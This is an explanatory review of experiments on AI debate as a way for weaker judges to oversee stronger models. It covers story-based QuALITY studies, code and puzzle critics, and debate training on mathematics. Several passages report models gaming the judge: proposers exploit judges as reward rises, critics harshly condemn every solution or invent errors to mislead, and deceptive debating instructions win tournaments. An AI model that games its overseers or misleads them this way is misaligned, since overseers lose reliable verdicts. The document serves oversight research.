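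|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. The human results come from 47 questions, each answered by several judges, so a few unusual questions could shift the results noticeably.

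### Why researchers plot accuracy against skill

An accuracy figure such as 76% describes one debater and one judge. Training makes the debater win more often, so researchers want to know whether judges become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Rewarding wins is useful if accuracy rises too, but if accuracy falls, more training will make the verdicts worse, even if they were good at the start.

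The trend also matters for questions without an answer key, where developers can count wins but cannot check whether the verdicts are correct. If winning and judge accuracy reliably rise together on questions with a key, developers could train on wins alone, but they would have to assume that the link also holds on questions without one.

Khan and colleagues measured the trend with 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of sampling and revision. A tournament gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ predict that debater 1 will beat debater 2 with probability

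$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 76% of the time. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge picked the correct answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings, but less often when consultants were more persuasive.

Khan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that every model won more often when it defended the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. That fits the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the models had already been trained as honest assistants, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Some of the advantage may come from this reluctance, and a model willing to deceive might not have it.

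The comparison also mixes persuasiveness with other abilities. The underlying model was the strongest predictor of a debater's rating, and GPT-4-Turbo also quoted the story more accurately than the weaker models. Arnesen and colleagues describe the trend among GPT-4-level debaters as ambiguous. Comparing one model at different stages of training is a cleaner test because the main difference is the amount of debate training.

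### The first training run

Radhakrishnan trained Claude 2 on 1,586 QuALITY questions and tested it on another 500. The debater became more persuasive with training, since later versions beat earlier ones. In the runs that also trained the judge, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50.

Radhakrishnan measured what the arguments contributed by training a "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers. Its accuracy stayed at about 67% throughout, so the arguments added about 6 points to the original judge's accuracy and nearly 11 to the trained judge's. If the questions were impossible to guess, a blind judge should score closer to 50%. General knowledge probably helped, because the sample included magazine articles, such as one on whether a president could get away with an affair, as well as fiction.

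The rise to 77.7% shows that a judge can learn to read debates better when it trains on correct answers, but not that training the debaters helped. To test that, Radhakrishnan held the judge fixed and compared its accuracy across debaters of different strengths. Radhakrishnan hoped that accuracy would rise with debater strength but found no strong effect, and suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show one.

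Judges' accuracy depended heavily on whether the two debaters were evenly matched, because a stronger debater could often win with the wrong answer. Self-play reduces this problem because the same model argues both sides.

### A gain of four points

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues looked for the same upward slope using the small Llama3-8B model. They tested it on 433 hard questions, leaving out any whose story appeared in the training transcripts. Training made the model better at winning. The final version beat its starting version, which had only learned to imitate existing debates, 82.5% of the time. Its win rate against the other versions was 67%, compared with 31% for the starting version.

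They then had each version debate a copy of itself. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the final version than with the starting version. They estimated that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a million. Nobody had rewarded the debaters for helping the judge, and the judge had never trained on their speeches.

Unlike training debaters, training consultants did not make the judge more accurate, although the judge sided with the final version of the consultant about half the time, up from 36% for the starting version. Two stronger versions of consultancy, which gave the judge a case for each answer, came closer to debate in judge accuracy but did not improve with training either.

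The four-point gain is modest, amounting to about 17 more correct verdicts on 433 questions. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, for example, the judge would make about a sixth fewer errors. With trained debaters, the judge was still wrong on roughly one question in five, compared with the half it would have got wrong by guessing.

Seventeen changed verdicts are too few to produce such a small p-value, so the calculation presumably pools many debates on the same questions. The p-value is strong evidence that training helped on these 433 questions, but not that the gain would be as large on other kinds of question.

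The judge's accuracy rose with the debater's skill on both easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues asked the starting model which answer to each question it would rather defend. They counted a question as easy if the model chose the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time, and as hard if it did not. Averaged over all versions of the debater, the judge was right on 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the hard ones.

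The debater was a small model, and the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, was more capable in almost every way but had not read the story. The experiment therefore shows that debate can give a judge information it lacks. It doesn't test whether a judge can follow debaters that reason better than it does, which is the situation debate is meant to handle.

The trained debaters were also far from expert. In one published debate, the question is whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. One debater says that its opponent's quotation does not appear in the story, then quotes the same sentence as the man's real words. Many speeches break off mid-sentence because they reached the length limit. Better debaters might help the judge more, but they might also find ways to mislead it that an 8-billion-parameter model never discovers. Arnesen and colleagues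 mention the risk that stronger models could confuse the judge with long, tangled arguments.

It isn't clear why this experiment found a trend when the Anthropic one did not, because the two differed in several ways that nobody has tested separately. This one used a second round of speeches, a different training method and a judge fine-tuned on human verdicts to give more realistic probabilities. Its debater also started from a much weaker model, which may have made it easier to improve.

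### Hidden-text experiments since 2024

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) again used QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, but improved the debaters' prompts instead of training their weights. The researchers began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters using these instructions competed in a tournament, the worse half of the instructions were dropped, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. The experiments used versions of the open model Qwen 2.5.

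In a run with the smallest model and ten questions, an instruction's rating had a correlation of 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions. This agrees with the earlier trend but adds only weak support, because ten questions are very few and the comparison included a control family of deliberately bad instructions, such as "You use incoherent arguments". Including very bad debaters can produce a high correlation even if the good ones hardly differ. In a larger run with 100 questions, instructions based on logic led for most of the tournament, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

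Reedi and colleagues also compared selecting instructions for persuasion with selecting them for helping the judge find the correct answer. Selecting for correct answers often gave better results on the questions used for selection, but lost more of that benefit on new questions. The difference was largest when few questions were used for selection, as few as three in some runs. With the middle-sized model and 100 questions, selecting for correct answers kept slightly more of its benefit. The study therefore gives some reason to think that selecting for persuasion is less likely to produce instructions that work only on particular questions, mainly when few questions are available.

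Guan and Hou used QuALITY in 2026 for their prover and estimator, but both could read the passage, and the small models barely learned. We can therefore learn little from their result about texts the judge cannot read. By then, Kenton and colleagues had moved debate training to mathematics, where the judge can see the whole problem.

One reason to move beyond the QuALITY experiments is that their questions are hard in an unusual way. The judge cannot read the story, so a debater can sometimes settle a question by showing it the right paragraph. In the 2018 proposal, the judge lacks time or ability, and the debaters reduce a hard problem to a step that it can check. Carro and colleagues relay a criticism from 2024 that verified quotations and private access to the text limit how well these experiments can test the theory behind debate.

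## Why did judges improve, and does the gain survive when nothing is hidden from them?

A debate could help a judge who has not read the story by presenting evidence for both answers instead of one, or by having each debater expose the flaws in the other's case. The hope in the 2018 proposal was that the benefit would come from exposing flaws. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy to find out which mattered, and most of the benefit came from showing the judge evidence for both answers.

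### Four ways to present the same case

In single consultancy, the judge reads two speeches by one consultant and has to guess how strong the other side's case would have been. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses the consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together. Debate differs from double consultancy only in that each debater reads the opponent's opening before writing a second speech.

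The table shows judge accuracy averaged over all versions of the trained models. It splits questions into easy and hard by which answer the starting model chose to defend.

| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

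Averaging helps when a judge agrees too readily with consultants. Suppose A is correct. A consultant for A brings the judge to 80% for A, and a consultant for B brings it to 60% for B, which is 40% for A. The first verdict is right and the second is wrong, but their average is 60% for A, which is right. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge did agree too readily. Before any consultant had been trained, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. This was one reason the team fine-tuned its judge.

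Letting the judge compare the two cases directly adds the next three points. Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate therefore appear before either side can reply to the other.

The last two points are harder to interpret because the debaters can reply to each other and also trained against an opponent, while the consultants trained alone. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues trained more models for one-turn debates, where neither side can reply and the judge sees the same format as in a one-turn double consultancy. Judges were as accurate with one-turn debates as with two-turn ones. In the second half of training, they were also more accurate with the models trained for debate than with those trained for consultancy, and the difference was statistically significant for every version of the consultant except the last. Some or all of the last two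 points may therefore come from training against an opponent rather than from the replies.

The replies were often poor. In the debate about why a family is travelling, each debater dismisses the other's argument as "a misinterpretation" of a character's words, which either side could say whichever answer is right. A better debater might write more helpful replies, or a better judge might make more use of them, so the result applies to these models and not to refutation in general. The results on hard questions leave that possibility open. Debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points on hard questions and 0.3 on easy ones, although 3.7 points is only five or six questions.

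Training changed how much of the story the judge saw. The final debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting version's. Consultants quoted 70% less after training, although this varied so much that the trend was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weak beside an opponent's quotation, whereas a consultant has no opponent. If so, the four-point gain from training may have come largely from the judge seeing more of the story.

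### What cancels between equal opponents

A small model helps to show why two equally skilled debaters can still leave a judge with the wrong answer. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let $p$ be the probability the judge gives to answer A after the debate. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = e + (s_A - s_B) + b$$

- The left side is the judge's log-odds for A. Zero means 50%, and a positive number favours A.
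- $e$ is the evidence that the debate puts before the judge, positive if it supports A.
- $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the debaters' persuasive skills, meaning their power to move the judge apart from the evidence.
- $b$ is the judge's leaning towards A before the debate.

Suppose A is correct and the evidence favours it slightly, at +0.5, but the judge leans towards B, at −1.5. In self-play the debaters are equally skilled, so $s_A - s_B$ is zero at any skill level. The total is −1.0, so the judge gives A a probability of 27%. Without the leaning, the judge would have given A 62%.

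Consultancy leaves the skill term in place. If a lone consultant has a skill of 2, arguing for A brings the total to +1, or 73% for A, and arguing for B brings it to −3, or 95% for B, so the judge sides with the consultant in both cases. Averaging the two totals gives −1, as in the debate, because hearing both sides removes the effect of skill but not the leaning.

In this model, making both debaters more persuasive does not improve accuracy. Training helps only if debaters learn to win by showing the judge more evidence, as the quotation counts suggest they did. Even doubling the evidence to +1.0 would not be enough here, since the judge would give A only a 38% probability.

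Experiments that hide the story from the judge barely test the leaning term. The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* usually began close to 50%, so a little evidence could decide their answer. A judge who starts with a firm view, as many would on a philosophical question, needs much more evidence to change their mind.

Researchers can remove the effect of some judge biases. If a judge prefers whichever answer comes first, researchers can present each debate in both orders and average the results, but this doesn't correct for a preference for the content of an answer.

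Human verdicts also give some reason to separate evidence from persuasion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's verdicts moved towards the debater whose case used a biased style of presentation (anchoring, fallacies, jargon or wordiness), even though the underlying evidence from the story was the same. The effect was clear when the four styles were pooled (p = .002), but each style had too few judges to establish an effect on its own. The effect might cancel if both debaters used such a style equally well.

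The model leaves out at least two complications. Debaters in the study by Khan and colleagues won more often when they defended the correct answer, so equal models may not be equally persuasive in a given debate, which would help the judge. A leaning may also change how the judge reads the evidence, and then the terms would not simply add up.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

If the judge can already read the whole problem, the debaters have to help by doing something other than quoting it, such as pointing out a mistake in reasoning. Three studies have tested this at length. None trained the debaters, so the results show what existing models do when prompted to debate.

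Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. For three sets, they hid an article from the judge. For the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, graduate-level science and questions about images, they hid nothing. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths took turns judging.

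With hidden articles, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's own guess for every judge but the weakest. Simply giving the judge the article worked better still. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate again beat consultancy, but its record against the judge answering alone was mixed:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = .037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
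- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse.

Comparing debate with the judge alone matters more than comparing it with consultancy. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can make a judge less accurate than it would be unaided, so debate can beat consultancy merely by avoiding that harm. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that consultancy was probably a weak baseline.

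They also tested debaters and consultants that argued for the answer they would choose themselves, which is closer to how training would work. Judges found a consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent was present, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. This trade-off is encouraging for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

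The models in that study are now old, and the 2024 team suspected that its judges had mainly learned to answer questions directly and had little practice judging debates. But the difficulty persists with newer models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of expert-level questions and kept only those on which two models disagreed and at least one was right. The judge was correct 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, and 62.1% of the time when the two models could instead look for the crux of their disagreement and change their minds.

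The drawback of that improvement is that the judge usually accepts the models' answer once they agree, so accuracy depends mostly on whether they agree on the correct one. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, but debate is meant for cases where supervisors cannot assume this.

### A critic worth hearing and a judge that checks

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge decide whether a visible solution is correct. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge gave a verdict. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

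They scored judges by macro-F1. For approvals, precision $P$ is the share of approved solutions that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Rejections get an F1 score in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A judge that approves everything when 61% of solutions are correct gets a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

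Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairs, tested on mathematics. This table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairs and includes a condition in which the judge reads the solution with no further argument.

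| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
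| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as successes because debate beat consultancy. The count falls to four if debate is instead compared with the solution alone. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and the solution alone scored 0.750, so the critic only undid the harm done by the proposer defending its own solution. The gains on code and puzzles for the three stronger pairs are large in both comparisons.

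A commenter on the June post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who split their verdicts more evenly between approval and rejection, even if the verdicts are random. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with measures without this bias, and the five differences from consultancy remained. In plain accuracy, debate's advantage for the three stronger pairs on code and puzzles was 8 to 11 points. The same commenter thought the set-up resembled an assisted grader more than a debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. A critic rewarded for winning every time might be less useful.

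Two conditions separated the successes from the failures in the original five pairings. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. A judge that only summarised both sides gained nothing.

The first condition explains why a model can be good at criticism and still not help the judge. Every model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but in the two failed pairings the critic was no better at checking than the judge. For the second condition, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of the sampled verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. The three successful judges had done so in at least 88% in both formats.

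When the critic helped, it usually gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that makes a program fail. For the successful pairs, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rejection rate for correct ones barely changed.

The evidence for the two conditions is thin. There were only five pairings, and in each one the conditions either both held or both failed, so the results can't show whether one would be enough. There are also signs that the judges checked less than the reviews suggest. In the code pairing where debate helped, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The June post suggests that judges may often have accepted the critic's verdict without checking it. Problems that defeat the critic are also likely to be harder for the judge, so the drop probably overstates how much the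 judge relied on the critic, but a judge that checked for itself should resist a mistaken critic better than this.

A stronger judge benefits less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in that pairing with a model as strong as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate scores barely changed, but consultancy scores rose from 0.692 to 0.805 because the new judge could find more errors by itself. The judge's prompt also affected the advantage. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and test the solution independently, and the smaller judge sometimes invented counterexamples using faulty arithmetic. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage with the smaller judge fell to 7.3 points.

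As in the story experiments, replies added almost nothing. For the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions whether they read a full debate or only the solution and the critic's first statement. The 2024 team found no benefit from extra turns, and Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds helped consultancy but not debate. Training may make replies more useful. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained models with a deliberately weakened judge and found that a critique followed by a rebuttal kept the judge more reliable than a critique alone. With their standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

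All of these scores depend on the answer key, which can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues had earlier used BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, and later found quality problems in 57% of the tasks. The instructions for one task called for a series of dates including both the first day and the last, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved, and the verdict was scored as a mistake. Errors like this can make a debate look worse because the debaters read the question carefully.

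### Judges who already have a view

Carro and colleagues chose questions on which judges would start with a belief, right or wrong, whereas the programming judges had no particular reason to favor a solution. The researchers wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 points about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds. Across five experiments, 507 people each answered the question, read a debate or consultancy, and answered again.

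Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 who had a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

These results favour debate, but less strongly than they appear to from the headline figures. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but with groups this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing.

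The study does show some people overcoming a wrong leaning. Before the debate, Carro and colleagues asked each participant a general question about the topic, such as whether people have ever built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. Of the 45 with the wrong general belief, nine answered the specific question correctly before the debate and 20 did afterwards. In terms of the earlier model, the evidence outweighed the leaning for some people, but more than half were still wrong.

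Another 89 people read a debate on one point and then answered a question about a different point on the same topic. One might read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, for example, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, and the second figure was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction, 95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transferred, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the group tested on the point under debate. But the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are consistent with either full transfer or a large loss.

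Weaker language models showed no consistent gain as judges. When these judges started from their own knowledge, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, which left the debaters little to add.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a right or wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4, when assigned a wrong belief, answered 13.1% of questions correctly before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. Assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for real ones, because the prompt told the models to answer from the assigned point of view and also to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, so some may have been playing the part.

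Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it must change a belief the judge already has. The story experiments fit this view. They also tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. The results from 2024 and those of Elasky and colleagues fit this too. The human judges fit it less well, because they improved even though the gap between them and the debaters was probably the largest.

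Combining votes from several judges can cancel leanings that differ between them. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But voting cannot remove a leaning that most of the group shares. Accuracy reached 86.1% in groups where most people began with the right general belief, but 44.4% where most began with the wrong one.

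## Does debate training make the model's own answers better?

In the story experiments, the researchers assigned the debaters' answers, so they could not test whether training improved the model's own answers. Three studies from 2026 let the proposer work out its own answer and checked it against a key. Two of them trained models on mathematics. The third, by Arcadia Alignment, imitated training with best-of-N on programming problems, puzzles and formal proofs. In all three, adding a critic generally led to more correct answers than relying on the judge alone, but the researchers disagree about whether the critic has to be trained too.

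### Two points higher at the peak

Kenton and colleagues trained the same starting model in three ways. In the baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution and voted, with no critic. In debate, the judge also read a critique. The third method, verifiable-reward training, used the answer key directly and gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. The team trained on half of the problems and measured answer accuracy on the other half, the validation set.

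| Training | Highest answer accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% |

The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own, and the proposer started slightly below that. The baseline, which trained the proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, added at least six points and made the proposer better at the problems than the judge. Adding a critic gained another two points, so most of the improvement came without one.

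Kenton and colleagues describe the result as recovering about 45% of the performance gap. They divide debate's gain over the baseline by the gain from verifiable rewards:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

This percentage is uncertain because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. Debate would have recovered 57% of the gap if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher.

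The team also calculates a 99.87% probability that debate's true peak is higher than the baseline's, which they acknowledge is overconfident. The calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent, although ten attempts at one problem give less information than one attempt at each of ten problems. It also pools the runs within each group. The three baseline runs differ only in their random seed, while the four debate runs have different word limits or prompts. The debate runs had similar peaks, which makes the pooling more reasonable.

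Some changes to the baseline did not help. In one variant, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, and the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. In another, the proposer had to write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

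The accuracy figures cover only final answers, so a solution with faulty reasoning counts as correct if it ends with the right number. Scoring only final answers also made the judge's work harder. If the critic finds a real error in the fourth line of a solution, the final answer might still be right, so the judge has to work out the answer for itself. In the 2018 proposal, the judge only has to check the disputed step.

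### Can the judge still tell right from wrong?

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the answer key:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{C_a W_r - C_r W_a}{\sqrt{(C_a + C_r)(W_a + W_r)(C_a + W_a)(C_r + W_r)}}$$

- $C_a$ is the number of correct solutions that the judge approves.
- $C_r$ is the number of correct solutions that it rejects.
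- $W_a$ is the number of wrong solutions that it approves.
- $W_r$ is the number of wrong solutions that it rejects.

An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are uncorrelated with the answer key, and −1 means every verdict is wrong.

An invented example shows the advantage of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over plain judge accuracy. Two judges each read 75 correct and 25 wrong solutions. The first approves all the correct solutions but also 20 of the wrong ones. The second approves 60 of the correct solutions and only 5 of the wrong ones. Both are accurate 80% of the time, but the first has an MCC of 0.40 and the second 0.54, and the first would reward most wrong answers. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject too many correct solutions, so it can detect exploitation by either player.

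Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the proposer's reward kept rising. Answer accuracy rose at first, peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held up.

In the baseline, accuracy fell along with MCC, so the extra reward cannot have come from better mathematics. A falling MCC alone would not prove that the model was exploiting the judge, because a model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot as it improves.

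Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why debate reached a higher peak. They suspect that a reliable judge lets the model learn mathematics for longer before persuasion becomes the easier way to earn reward.

### Why staying at the peak matters more than its height

The baseline's 72.6% depends on choosing the point in each run where the model was most accurate, which the team could find from the validation results. A developer without an answer key would see only the reward, which was still rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so picking the version with the highest reward would mean picking a less accurate model.

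Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed roughly level. Stopping late would therefore reduce accuracy little, and a developer who had to guess when to stop might gain much more than two points from using debate. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak.

Even without an answer key, a developer can check whether the players are still improving. The ordinary win rate can stay the same while both players get better, so the team matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Proposers kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and critics until about 25%. The team found no clear sign that the players were cycling through strategies that beat one another in turn.

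This test uses only the judge's verdicts, so it would also work on philosophical questions. It can show that the players have settled on their strategies, but not that those strategies lead to correct answers.

### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

If the judge can solve the problems itself, it may need little help from the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. With the weaker judge, judge reliability and answer accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic.

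Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. The weakened judge's MCC was lower throughout but fell at about the same rate. The team suggests that how fast the MCC falls may matter more than how high it is, although a less reliable judge slows learning. The result is also consistent with Elasky and colleagues, who found that rebuttals barely changed verdicts in experiments without training but did not conclude that rebuttals would be useless during training.

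In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but rose during training to about the same peak, with or without a critic. Early in training, the proposer sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally, presumably because correct solutions won more often.

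The critic still helped maintain accuracy, as it did in the ordinary runs. Without one, the proposer spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt, and later began to exploit the judge anyway.

The team also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors, and the judge often believed them, yet the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic.

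These runs are a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A model can fairly easily learn to ignore an instruction in its prompt, but a tendency to deceive acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove. The correction also depends on a judge that usually prefers correct answers. If the judge shared a mistaken belief with the proposer, the same training would reward the mistake.

### Better answers from a worsening judge

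The other training study, by Wells and colleagues, used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the proposer and critic and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a public set of competition questions. The team compared consultancy, verifiable rewards and two forms of debate. The shorter debate had a solution and a critique, and the longer one added a rebuttal and a final statement from the critic.

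Answer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. Both forms of debate did better than consultancy and worse than verifiable rewards. When Qwen3 itself served as the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. That judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic had little to add.

The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team presents them as an illustration. The team also spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy, which may explain some of debate's advantage.

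After about 50 training steps in the longer debates, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, but the proposer's answers kept improving. The judge's accuracy fell mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly.

This is possible because the training compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Later, with a harsher critic, it approves only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now makes many more mistakes, but a correct solution still gets four times the reward of a wrong one on average, so training still favours it. If the judge approved 5% of both, the reward would no longer favour correct solutions. This may have nearly happened in the early runs by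 Kenton and colleagues, where the critic won almost every debate until they added word limits.

Arcadia Alignment makes the same argument about judges in general, that the proposer can improve without the judges' verdicts becoming more accurate, as long as those verdicts favour correct answers on average.

A theoretical result is less reassuring. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn the judge's standard from one verdict at a time. Suppose the best possible learner would make $d$ mistakes with a judge that never errs. On some problems, $k$ wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, $k$ wrong labels need only add about $k$ mistakes, plus some smaller terms.

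The result describes the worst case, and a judge's errors may do far less harm on real mathematics problems. But it shows that the harm depends on more than the number of errors. Random errors may largely average out, while a few errors on crucial points can repeatedly mislead the learner.

### Code, puzzles and proofs

Arcadia Alignment ran best-of-N experiments to test whether the benefit extends beyond competition mathematics. The tasks were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems from miniF2F. The theorems had to be proved in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged by answering "yes" or "no", and its probability of "yes" was the proposer's score.

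The researchers chose problems that Sonnet solved more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. They compared a random solution with the one that scored best.

On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy as selection became stronger, because the judge approved solutions that looked right but were wrong. Adding a critic reversed this trend, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and more turns of debate raised it further.

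In the Lean results, a critic improved accuracy, but a rebuttal lowered it and raised the proposer's win rate, which suggests that the rebuttals misled the judge. One possible reason is that the judge could not run Lean. If the critic said that a lemma did not exist and the proposer insisted that it did, the judge could not check.

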